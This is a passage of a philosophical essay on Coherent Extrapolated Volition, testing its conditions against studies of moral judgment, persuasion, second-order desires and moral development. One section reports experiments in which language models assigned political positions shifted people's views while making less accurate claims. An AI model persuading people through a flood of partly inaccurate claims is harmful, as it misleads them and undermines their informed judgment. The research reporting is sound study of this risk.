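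People can reasonably learn from the first case and apply the lesson to the second, but this probably doesn't explain the philosophers' answers about the doctrine, because by then they had all read all of the cases and should have learned the same things. Schwitzgebel suspects that skill in philosophy is partly skill at finding principles to justify judgments one has already made. If so, thinking faster might only make people better at justifying those judgments.

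*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, gave expertise and reflection a better chance to help. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

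The extra thought didn't reduce the effect of order. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The effect was no smaller for philosophers who said they already had stable opinions. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same in one order and 56% did in the other.

Wording also affected the philosophers' choices. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Both options save 200 people on average. In problems of this kind, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when the options counted deaths, but only 32% did when the options counted people saved. This difference could arise if people reasonably took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", but Schwitzgebel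 and Cushman point out that this reading should have had the same influence on the second problem people saw, and it didn't.

This time, however, the order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed double effect (59% in one order, 62% in the other). The evidence that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their judgments of cases is therefore weaker than the evidence that those judgments shift with the order.

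We can't conclude much about CEV from people who thought for 98 seconds, because an extrapolated self could go through the cases in every order and would know about the order effect. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked what would happen if philosophers learned about the effect and then reconsidered. Schwitzgebel thought that learning about it might well weaken the effect, but could also strengthen it by making them more anxious to be consistent. He added that their answers might become stable and still be wrong.

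### Insight and manipulation

The order in which people consider two cases has a mild influence on their judgments. A spiral of pixels that hacks a human brain would have a much stronger influence and would change people's minds without giving them any reasons, so it is easy to say that an extrapolated self should not look at it. An orator who could persuade anyone of anything is a little harder to exclude because he does give reasons, although his reasons for the opposite conclusion would have impressed his audience just as much.

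The hardest case is a novel that turns altruists into egoists. Suppose it contains no false statements or errors of logic, but its readers often stop caring about anyone but themselves. An altruist hears about this and realizes that it would have the same effect on her. She considers the book a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had finally let her see what matters in life. Should her extrapolated self read it?

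Arbital has people assess the validity of the arguments they consider, but this won't exclude the egoist novel. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Whatever earns lasting fame is good, and a glorious death earns lasting fame, so a glorious death is good" is valid. To know whether to believe the conclusion, a Greek has to decide whether lasting fame is always good, and he can't do that by checking the logic. The novel may not contain an argument at all, and may just make a selfish life look attractive.

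One possible test is whether the orator could have persuaded you of the opposite just as easily. If so, you should not trust the view he gave you. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the orator convinces 90% of his listeners whether he is right or wrong. Being convinced should then leave your probability at 50%. If he convinced 90% of people when he was right and only 30% when he was wrong, being convinced should raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

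This works well on the evidential reading, where there is something for persuasion to be right about. On the constitutive reading there isn't, so we would need a reason other than unreliability to exclude the orator.

The test also gives odd results. Most people love the town they grew up in and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but we don't usually call this manipulation. Perhaps the test should apply only to views about what is right for everyone. Even then the novel would pass, because it persuades people of egoism through what it says and could not persuade them of anything else.

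### When more arguments make people less accurate

Real persuaders are less powerful than the orator, but some can argue for whatever position they are given. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They assigned the models positions to argue for from a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

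A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points, the largest of any strategy in the study. Appealing to the listener's own moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. These results seem to support the hope that people change their minds because of evidence.

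But the researchers also had 466,769 of the models' claims checked for accuracy, and claims tended to be less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

People seem to have responded to how much evidence they heard, with little regard to whether it was true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and each additional claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points.

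This is a problem for a condition that asks people to consider more arguments. Someone who hears 25 claims in a conversation has considered more than someone who hears ten, but she may come away with more false beliefs. The first of the four conditions would help by correcting those beliefs, but she would still have heard only the true claims that favored one side. She would also need to hear the other side from someone equally good at arguing for it. Otherwise the result would depend partly on who had the better advocate. Advocates are also improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now persuade people better than human experts can.

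### Asking the person

We could instead ask whether the person approves of the method of persuasion, but her answer depends on when we ask. The altruist would refuse to read the novel if we asked her beforehand, but after reading it she would recommend it to her friends.

Approval afterwards is too easy a test to pass. Someone who takes a pill that makes murder seem right will probably be glad he took it. Waiting a while would exclude some cases, such as that of a man who agrees to something during a rousing speech and regrets it the next morning. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. But a view that lasts a month isn't necessarily an insight, since some brainwashing lasts for life.

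Approval beforehand is more demanding. It makes sense to ask for it before anyone knows where the method leads because, as Arbital notes, people find it easier to agree on a way of settling a question when they don't yet know the answer. The altruist might approve of reading widely and listening to objections. That would allow the novel. She could exclude it by adding that nothing should make her stop caring about other people. But a Greek could likewise add that nothing should make him stop caring about glory, and this would exclude every argument that might have improved him.

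Some people would also approve of bad methods. A man might want to read only the books his church permits, and to settle his beliefs for good at twenty. If we respect his choice, there will be many arguments he never considers. If we don't, we need a reason for preferring our method to his.

We could ask for approval at every step instead. Yudkowsky says that he does not know which arguments would move him, and that he judges the new parts of himself as he discovers them rather than accepting them blindly. This is appealing, but he has to judge each new influence with whatever values the earlier ones have left him. The altruist might agree with the first chapter of the novel, which tells her that she is too hard on herself, and then with the second, which tells her that her friends take advantage of her. She could approve of every chapter and still be an egoist by the end. A good moral education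 could also change someone's values a great deal through steps like these.

Yudkowsky gives people a much simpler rule for dealing with each other. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friends should accept that, because they are bad at predicting what he would come to think and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. The rule protects Fred from interference, but it isn't a test of whether he is right to disagree.

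### Who directs the change

Another proposal holds that a change in values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow it down, stop it or redirect it. For example, two people might come to love jazz in different ways. The first is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Most of us would see nothing wrong with the first change and a lot wrong with the second, whatever we think of jazz.

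This explains our reaction to the two jazz lovers well, and it doesn't require us to know which values are correct. It also allows for intermediate cases. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a website keeps recommending jazz videos has more control than the cult member and less than the man who went looking for jazz.

But being able to stop isn't much protection when the influence weakens the wish to stop. The altruist can put the novel down at any page, but she may want to less and less as she reads. Giving up control isn't always bad, either. Someone might sensibly commit himself to a long course of treatment that he can't leave. People also learn things they didn't choose to learn. A cruel landlord who overhears his tenants talking about him may be ashamed of himself, although he never set out to improve.

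The proposal is also about legitimacy, which differs from moral progress. If pressing a button made everyone peaceful, the change would be illegitimate because nobody would have directed their own part in it, but it might still be a great improvement. Conversely, a man could choose his own reading with great care and become crueler.

Applying it to CEV raises a further difficulty, since the thinking there is hypothetical. We could imagine an extrapolated self who chooses which arguments to hear and when to stop. If he were as incurious as some real people, he would hear very few. If we make him hear all of them, as Arbital's summary of CEV suggests, he no longer directs the process, and what he hears includes the egoist novel.

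### Arguments and what people do

Ordinary moral persuasion usually mixes the things these tests try to separate. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half discussed the ethics of eating meat for one 50-minute class, and the rest discussed charity. The meat groups read an article against eating meat by the philosopher James Rachels and could also watch an 11-minute film with factory farm footage.

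The researchers then looked at campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change.

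Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know whether the argument or some other part of the teaching led students to buy less meat. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) repeated the experiment with teaching assistants who had a variety of diets, and showed the film in only about half the classes. Meat purchases fell again, from 30% to 23%, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 students.

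The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected good reasoning to move students in that direction, if it moved them at all. The teaching assistants discussed both sides, but the assigned reading argued for only one. In Archimedes' Syracuse, the same method would probably have meant giving students an essay defending whatever the city's learned men agreed on.

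The change may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study of 215 students in ten economics classes, half of which learned how meat affects the climate and health. Among students in the classes that learned this, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

Philosophy professors have had far more exposure to these arguments than any of the students. They are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating about as much of it. Ethicists also do no better than other professors at answering students' emails, returning library books or keeping in touch with their mothers. Another argument probably wouldn't change the behavior of a professor who already believes he shouldn't eat meat but does so anyway.

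## Being more the people we wish we were

A torturer who knows exactly what pain is like and enjoys inflicting it might still wish he didn't enjoy it. Under Yudkowsky's third condition, we consider what he would want if that wish came true, so the condition can remove a desire that no fact or argument would remove.

Yudkowsky explains the condition with a darker story about Fred, the man with the two boxes. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and someone needs to stop him. Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve in any case, on his own ethical grounds. He asks only whether killing Steve would count as *helping Fred*.

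Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, so Yudkowsky checks whether the hope depends on the myth. He finds that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years even after Fred stopped believing in such beings. He also finds that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and that Fred's talk about protecting other people is a rationalization. When Yudkowsky reduces the imagined Fred's hatred, Fred no longer wants to kill Steve and is horrified that he ever did.

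The horror proves little by itself, because if we removed Fred's conscience instead, he might look back on his old scruples with contempt. We have a reason to remove the hatred and keep the conscience only because Fred wants to lose his hatred. How he reached his decision matters too. If he believed that Steve was about to kill someone, a Fred without hatred might still want to stop Steve, and we would have to find out whether the belief was true.

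Yudkowsky considers this a medium-distance extrapolation, because Fred would need a lot of explanation before he agreed with it. Yudkowsky suspects that it would seem much closer if people routinely modified their own minds. We would then think of Fred's regret after losing his hatred much as we think of his regret after opening the wrong box.

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. But he doesn't want an AI's designers to decide which emotions are humane. If they extrapolated people's compassion and left out their hatred, they would be relying on their own judgment that compassion is better. He wants to consult each person's judgment instead. So if a man considers compassion a weakness, the condition will remove it from his extrapolated self.

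### Desires about desires

Fred's wish to be free of hatred is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires famous in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He describes a drug addict who wants to take his drug and also wants to stay off it. These first-order desires conflict, and the addict wants to act on the desire to stay off the drug. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. If the addict takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it.

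Some second-order desires are not volitions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but not want to act on it. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who has no second-order volitions at all. He acts on whichever desire is stronger, to take the drug or to refrain, and doesn't care which one that is.

Frankfurt was trying to explain what it is to be a person and to have free will. The third condition requires more, because it gives people's wishes about their desires authority over those desires. In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson questioned this authority, arguing that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If Fred wants to kill Steve and also wants to be rid of that desire, his two desires conflict, and it isn't obvious that one should win just because it is *about* the other. A man brought up in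 a feud might notice that his hatred of his family's enemies is fading, and wish that he hated them more.

Asking whether Fred wants to want to be rid of his hatred just adds a third desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. Watson thought this was an arbitrary place to stop.

Watson thought that authority came from people's judgments about what is worth doing. One of his examples is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing worthwhile in doing this, so he can reject the urge without a second-order desire against it. On Watson's view, Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing would be the main reason his hatred lacks authority, and his wish to lose his hatred would matter because it follows from that belief.

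This explains better than Frankfurt's theory why we take Fred's side against his own hatred. But it makes the condition depend on people's opinions about what is worthwhile, and those opinions can be worse than their desires. A young Greek might be afraid of battle and ashamed of his fear. If he became more the person he wished he were, he would go gladly to a glorious death.

### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Edwards

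In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) describes three people whose ideals were much worse than the Greek's. He examines what happens when a bad morality conflicts with sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow-feeling.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has been helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks of the woman who owns Jim, who has never done Huck any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked, because the children belong to another man. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe, while Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, finds he can't, and says the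 man is white.

Bennett points out that Huck's conscience and all the reasons he can think of favor turning Jim in. Huck protects Jim only because he feels sick at the thought of betraying him, and afterwards he blames his failure to turn him in on cowardice. If Huck were the braver person he wishes he were, he would hand Jim over.

Back on the raft, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Yudkowsky would call this "muddle", since Huck would regret either choice. Huck decides to stop trying to do right and instead do whatever comes handiest at the time, which makes him something like one of Frankfurt's wantons. Bennett expects the results to be good because Huck is kind. But he thinks Huck would still be better off with decent principles, which could guide him when he was angry, depressed or selfish.

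James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't deserve praise, because he didn't believe he ought to help Jim, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument. The third condition has a problem whoever is right, because it favors the Huck who would have betrayed his friend.

Heinrich Himmler ran the SS and the Nazi concentration camps. His ideal was to overcome pity, but he didn't want to stop feeling it. In a speech to SS generals, he praised men who had seen a thousand corpses lying side by side and had remained "decent fellows". He thought his men had to avoid both becoming heartless and having nervous breakdowns. So he wanted them to have a desire without acting on it, like Frankfurt's doctor. Himmler himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician blamed on a division in his mind. If he had been more the man he wished he were, he would presumably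 have organized the same murders without getting ill.

Bennett's third example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, whose morality he considers worse than Himmler's. Edwards believed sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever, and he seems to have felt no pity for them. He wrote that the saints in heaven will see the damned in torment and rejoice. For a believer who hopes to become one of those saints, being more the person he wishes he were would mean losing whatever pity he still has.

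### Correcting the ideals first

A defender of CEV can reply that nobody should use this condition alone. An extrapolated Huck would also know more and have thought for longer. Later in the novel, he is surprised that Jim misses his family as much as a white man would. If he had known this from the start, and had thought carefully about whether one person can own another, he might have wished he were the kind of person who helps slaves escape. Himmler thought killing the Jews was necessary to "cleanse the soil". If he had known that the Jews were no threat to Germany, he would have had much less reason to want the strength to murder them. And if there is no hell, Edwards's saints have no torments of the damned to rejoice at.

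This reply is good, although it works best if people gain the knowledge before they change themselves, since someone who has already got rid of his pity might learn the same facts and feel nothing. Knowledge also can't correct the parts of an ideal that don't depend on facts. Himmler said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging an antitank ditch, this interested him only insofar as the ditch got finished. It is hard to see what fact about Russians he was missing. Edwards was probably wrong about hell, but he also argued that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad and so deserves infinite punishment. Learning that there is no hell would not show him what is wrong with that argument.

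Bennett suggests that people should also check their principles against their sympathies. His example is the English poet Wilfred Owen, an enthusiastic soldier until his experiences in the First World War turned him into something close to a pacifist. In one poem, Owen describes a man choking to death in a gas attack, and says that nobody who had seen it would go on telling children, in the words of the Roman poet Horace, that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Owen could no longer hold this principle after seeing what it led to.

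But sympathy can be wrong too. When a sick child screams and clings to his mother, her sympathy may lead her to keep the doctor away. Bennett also thinks a soldier fighting the Nazis would have been right not to let the horrors he saw turn him into a pacifist. So people need to know when to follow their sympathies. We think Huck should have followed his because we already reject slavery, but Bennett admits that nobody can identify the faults in his own morality this way. He is sure his own morality could be improved, by which he means that it could change in ways he would be glad of afterwards. But if Huck lost his sympathy for Jim and became a conscientious slave-catcher, he would probably be glad of that change too.

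### Do people wish to be kinder?

Yudkowsky is also optimistic because he thinks most people have some wish to be better, a wish that looks culturally universal to him. But he calls this "worthless reasoning" because it relies on intuition. He adds that history books rarely include interviews with people of below-average character, so we may think too well of humanity. If most people turned out to be selfish, CEV would have a serious problem, since it acts on what people agree about.

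For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well the same questions about them. Both groups were less interested in changing the participants' moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in changing traits like anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was true even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait the participants already had.

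Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, reports the changes that one group of participants wanted most. Becoming less anxious was among the top three for 48%, and becoming less depressed for 44%. Only 9% included becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general.

These figures are less damaging to CEV than they look. Someone may most want to be less anxious and still be glad to become kinder. The extrapolation isn't limited to three changes, so it could include both. Participants also wanted to be less angry, which is close to what Fred wanted, although the researchers did not class anger as a moral trait.

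More worryingly, Sun and Goodwin also found that although people generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they had the most room for improvement, this tendency was weaker for moral traits. In its summary of related research, *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports no correlation between how honest and humble people are and how much they want to change in this respect. It reports a positive correlation for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, so the most manipulative people tend to be the keenest to become more so, or at least the least keen to become less so. If that is right, the condition might do the least for the people who most need to improve.

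In *What's In It for Me?* (2025), Jonathan Berman and Sun report four studies of why people in Britain avoid moral improvement. Participants avoided it because they believed that they were already very moral and that other changes would do more to make them happy and help them reach their goals, not because they thought it would be especially difficult.

CEV could correct the first of these beliefs. A man who overestimates his own honesty is mistaken about a fact, and if he knew how often he lied, he might wish that he lied less. But he might be right that becoming calmer would make him happier than becoming fairer would.

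*How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* gives more support to Yudkowsky's hope. In two studies with 1,818 participants in total, researchers asked people for one change they could make to become more moral. The most common answers were about becoming more compassionate, and people mentioned doing more good more often than doing less harm. But because the question was about becoming more moral, the answers don't show how many people would have mentioned compassion if asked simply what they wished for.

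### Seeing our own values in other people

Someone might object that people want to be good deep down, whatever they write in questionnaires, and most of us do seem to believe this about each other. In 2014, the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported experiments on what people attribute to someone's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of a person. Lee and Feldman repeated two of these experiments with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025).

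In the first study, participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse, such as a neglectful parent who became a loving one, or the reverse. Each participant read about four good changes and four bad ones. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.1 of the bad ones.

The second experiment used changes that liberals and conservatives might judge differently. Participants rated, on a nine-point scale, how much each change came from the person's true self. Liberals' ratings averaged 6.1 for liberal changes, such as a sexist coming to treat women as equals, and 4.9 for conservative changes, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives' ratings averaged 5.6 for the liberal changes and 6.6 for the conservative changes.

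In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman discuss a case like Huck's. A Christian man is attracted to other men and believes homosexuality is a sin. Liberals tend to think the attraction belongs to his true self, and conservatives tend to think it doesn't. Both might therefore say they want to help him be who he really is, while trying to change him in opposite directions. The paper concludes that the true self is a "hopeful phantasm". People attribute to it whatever they themselves value, and keep believing in it regardless of the evidence.

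These findings should make us less sure that the real Huck is the one who protects Jim. We may think so mainly because we agree with what he did. But the third condition, as Yudkowsky states it, uses the wishes people actually have about themselves, so it doesn't require anyone to have a true self. If the Christian man wishes to lose his attraction to men, the condition taken alone removes it. Many people would object strongly to that result. They could argue that he would wish for something else if he knew more, but they would need to check that they weren't just assuming he would come to agree with them.

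### Wishing for values one does not have yet

People may also want to become better without knowing what that would be like. Yudkowsky expects that this can make them less predictable, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be could make millions of later decisions differently depending on what he chooses. But Yudkowsky thinks the wish to be better can also make someone more predictable. For example, a person who can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might be certain to move to Australia if he were nicer.

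The philosopher Agnes Callard gives the fullest account of such wishes in her book *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though so far it bores her. She can't yet value the music as a music lover does. She may need the prospect of a good grade, or some chocolate, to keep listening, but the grade isn't her only reason for taking the class. Callard calls her reason "proleptic". The student partly understands why the music is worth loving, knows that her understanding is partial, and expects to understand it better later. The man who went to jazz concerts because he suspected he was missing something was doing much the same.

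Fred already understands what is wrong with his hatred, so he can describe the person he wants to be. Callard's student can't do this very well. She may end up loving different music than she expected, and for different reasons. Callard therefore gives authority to the later self, who can see what the student was only beginning to see.

Yudkowsky thinks you must start from your present self's judgment. He says that you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because you would need the definition to know who counted as wiser. You can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting person the same question. Each step takes you further from where you started. The student could also come to love music in small steps, so the two accounts may often recommend the same path. They differ over whose judgment should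 prevail if she ends up somewhere she would not have approved of.

Callard's account helps explain some kinds of moral progress. A selfish man might volunteer at a hospice because he vaguely senses that his life lacks something, and come to care about the patients in a way he could not have imagined. But a recruit to the SS could go through a similar process. The shootings make him sick, the older men assure him that he will understand in time, and he treats his disgust as a sign of immaturity, just as the student treats her boredom.

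Callard describes aspiration as a kind of learning, so she could reply that the recruit learns nothing, because the shootings have no value for him to discover. This reply fits the evidential reading of CEV, but a defender of the constitutive reading would need another reason to deny that the hardened recruit is the recruit's extrapolated self.

### Self-knowledge and self-control

Self-knowledge later replaced this condition. Arbital illustrates it with someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes and would change his mind about the law.

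Replacing the wish to be better with self-knowledge has advantages. Self-knowledge is a kind of knowledge, so the condition no longer depends on whether a person's ideals are good. "Find out why you want this" would be useful advice to Archimedes, whatever kind of person he wished he were. Self-knowledge may also be enough to stop Fred. Once he realizes that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, his belief that hatred never justifies killing gives him a reason not to, even if he still hates Steve. And merely understanding himself better would not turn Edwards into a saint who delights in other people's pain.

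But some people understand themselves and still can't change. A man may know that he hates foreigners because his father did, be ashamed of it, and hate them anyway. The original condition would remove his hatred, but self-knowledge would not. Self-knowledge also helps only if people disapprove of what they find. The man who wants to outlaw green shoes changes his mind because he thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law. If he thought that people who wear green shoes deserved his bitterness, he could look at the printout and carry on with his campaign.

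The added self-control might help the man who hates foreigners to treat them decently. But, as Arbital acknowledges, it raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts. With more self-control, Huck would have told the slave hunters the truth. Himmler's policies required a great deal of self-control. We may be reluctant to say that Huck showed weakness of will, but that may only be because we approve of his lie. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) suggests that people's judgments about weakness of will depend on whether they find the behavior morally good or bad.

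More self-knowledge might have helped Huck see that he got his conscience from a slave-owning society. He would then have had some reason to distrust it, but Bennett thinks he couldn't conceive of any morality except the one he had learned there. Jim had already shown him another one by saying he would steal his own children out of slavery, but Huck was sorry to hear it and thought his friend had lowered himself.

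## Growing up farther together

Huck found out how much Jim loved his children because the two of them shared a raft. If he had spent those weeks thinking by himself, he would have had only the conscience he brought from home. Under the fourth condition, extrapolated selves develop in one another's company rather than alone.

Yudkowsky has two reasons for extrapolating people together rather than in isolation. People will go on influencing each other, so a forecast that ignored this would be inaccurate. He also thinks some of this influence makes people nicer, and he wants CEV to include that effect.

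These reasons can conflict, because an accurate forecast would also include bullies, demagogues and advertisers. Yudkowsky therefore allows CEV to leave out social influences that it judges "not worth extrapolating". He says it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk TV show. But leaving such things out changes the forecast from what people would become to what they would become in better company, and someone has to decide which company is better.

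Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might be nice, or might become nice when extrapolated. Growing up together could help, since kind people's ideas can spread to everyone else. But he also imagines the other 80% making sure that the 20% grow up selfish too.

### Time and company

"Growing up farther together" combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. One is that people's values mature as time passes. A hermit who became gentler over fifty years alone in a cave would support this claim. Another is that values mature through contact with other people. Yudkowsky adds, in his remark about niceness, that some kinds of contact make people kinder. Other kinds could make them crueler, and Huck, for example, learned his respect for slavery from the people he grew up among.

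The evidence that people need to talk with others to change their minds is mixed. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier experiments, people who received information about an issue but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. But *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes research on citizens' juries, in which ordinary people study an issue and then discuss it. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they read and reflected individually than during the formal discussions.

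Li and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in online groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants watched an unrelated video for seven minutes. Others answered written questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The rest explored the same questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral.

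The discussions were best after people talked to the chatbot, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher than after the video and 0.27 higher than after the written questions. Thinking alone for seven minutes therefore seems to have added very little. People who had talked to the chatbot also tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, while the others changed theirs afterwards. So a person may benefit from a good questioner, even one with no opinions to offer. However, the researchers scored the discussions on qualities like respect and well-justified arguments, so the scores don't measure whether anyone ended up with better values.

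### Is growing up an improvement?

We don't say that a man has grown up when he becomes bitter and suspicious with age, because "growing up," unlike "growing older," implies that the later state is better. If the condition requires only that more time pass, it can't distinguish the bitter man from the hermit. If it requires that people mature, we need to know what counts as maturity.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg offered the best-known answer. One of his questions was whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in whether they said yes or no, and he sorted those reasons into six stages. In the first two, people think about punishment and then about what they can get in return. In the next two, they want to be good members of their family and circle, and then to uphold the law. In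 the last two, they appeal to a social contract or to universal principles of justice, which can show that a law is wrong.

Kohlberg reported that people go through these stages in the same order and don't skip any, although many stop partway. This order looks like the sort of meta-criterion Yudkowsky wanted, because it ranks ways of thinking without specifying what Heinz should do, and it seems to rest on observation.

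But a fixed order doesn't show that the later stages are better. If people reliably became cautious before they became stubborn, that wouldn't make stubbornness more mature. Kohlberg knew this, and argued separately that each stage can solve problems the previous one can't. Someone who just wants to uphold the law, for instance, has no way to criticize an unjust law. This is a good argument, but a philosophical one, and the top of the scale depends on it heavily because so few of Kohlberg's subjects reached the sixth stage that he eventually stopped scoring it.

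Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought he had mistaken one kind of morality for maturity. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she points out that he based his scale on interviews with boys. She compares the answers of two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy doubts he should. If Heinz went to prison, she says, his wife might get sick again with nobody to help her, so the couple should talk to the druggist or find a way to borrow the money. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy seems to be about a stage behind Jake.

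Gilligan thinks Amy is answering a different question, about how to keep these people from abandoning each other. Later reviews found little difference between the scores of men and women, so Kohlberg's scale may not have treated women as unfairly as Gilligan believed. But her objection to the idea of maturity doesn't depend on the scores. If a psychologist had put Amy's concern for relationships at the top of the scale, Jake would have been rated less mature than Amy.

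Yudkowsky faces a similar problem with infants, though he has no list of stages. If CEV extrapolated the mind of a six-month-old by itself, he says, it might produce a kind of super-infant rather than an adult, because the idea that the infant should become an adult comes from its genes and parents, not from its own mind. He suggests that humanity might require six-year-olds to grow into eighteen-year-olds before they decide what to become next, and he leaves open whether an adult could then choose to go back to being six.

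Parents can guide a child toward adulthood because they have met many adults, but we have no example of a grown-up humanity to guide us. If we told Archimedes to "grow up", he would probably think of a brave man who governs his household firmly. Telling him to discuss his views with people who disagree would be more useful, because he could do that without knowing where it led.

### The rules of the discussion

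The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed rules for such a discussion. Anyone who can speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their wishes and needs. Nobody may use force or pressure to stop them. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it.

Habermas and Yudkowsky both describe a process without specifying its results, but they filter out influences differently. Habermas's rules allow any opinion but forbid threats, so a slave owner may defend slavery but may not whip the slave who answers him. Yudkowsky's example of trash-talk TV concerns what people watch, so it is harder to say why it should be excluded. Habermas also wanted real people to hold the discussion, because others can easily misjudge their needs, while CEV has to predict what they would say.

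Habermas thought that anyone who argues seriously already accepts these rules. If a man tries to convince you with reasons while threatening to hit you for disagreeing, he undermines his own attempt. But this doesn't show that anyone has to argue with everyone, since the citizens of a Greek city could argue seriously with each other without asking any slaves for their opinion.

Yudkowsky would begin the extrapolation with everyone alive today. To explain why he wouldn't choose a smaller group, he asks what advice he would give to members of al-Qaeda who were programming a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. He would want them to consult people outside Islam, and they would want him to consult people outside his own culture, so he thinks he and they should both include everyone. He would let humanity decide later whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say in the decision.

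He is also reluctant to give wise or kind people extra votes, because this "smacks of disenfranchisement". But equal votes don't give people equal influence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that the early steps of idealizing a group can change its balance of power, as we know from everyday life.

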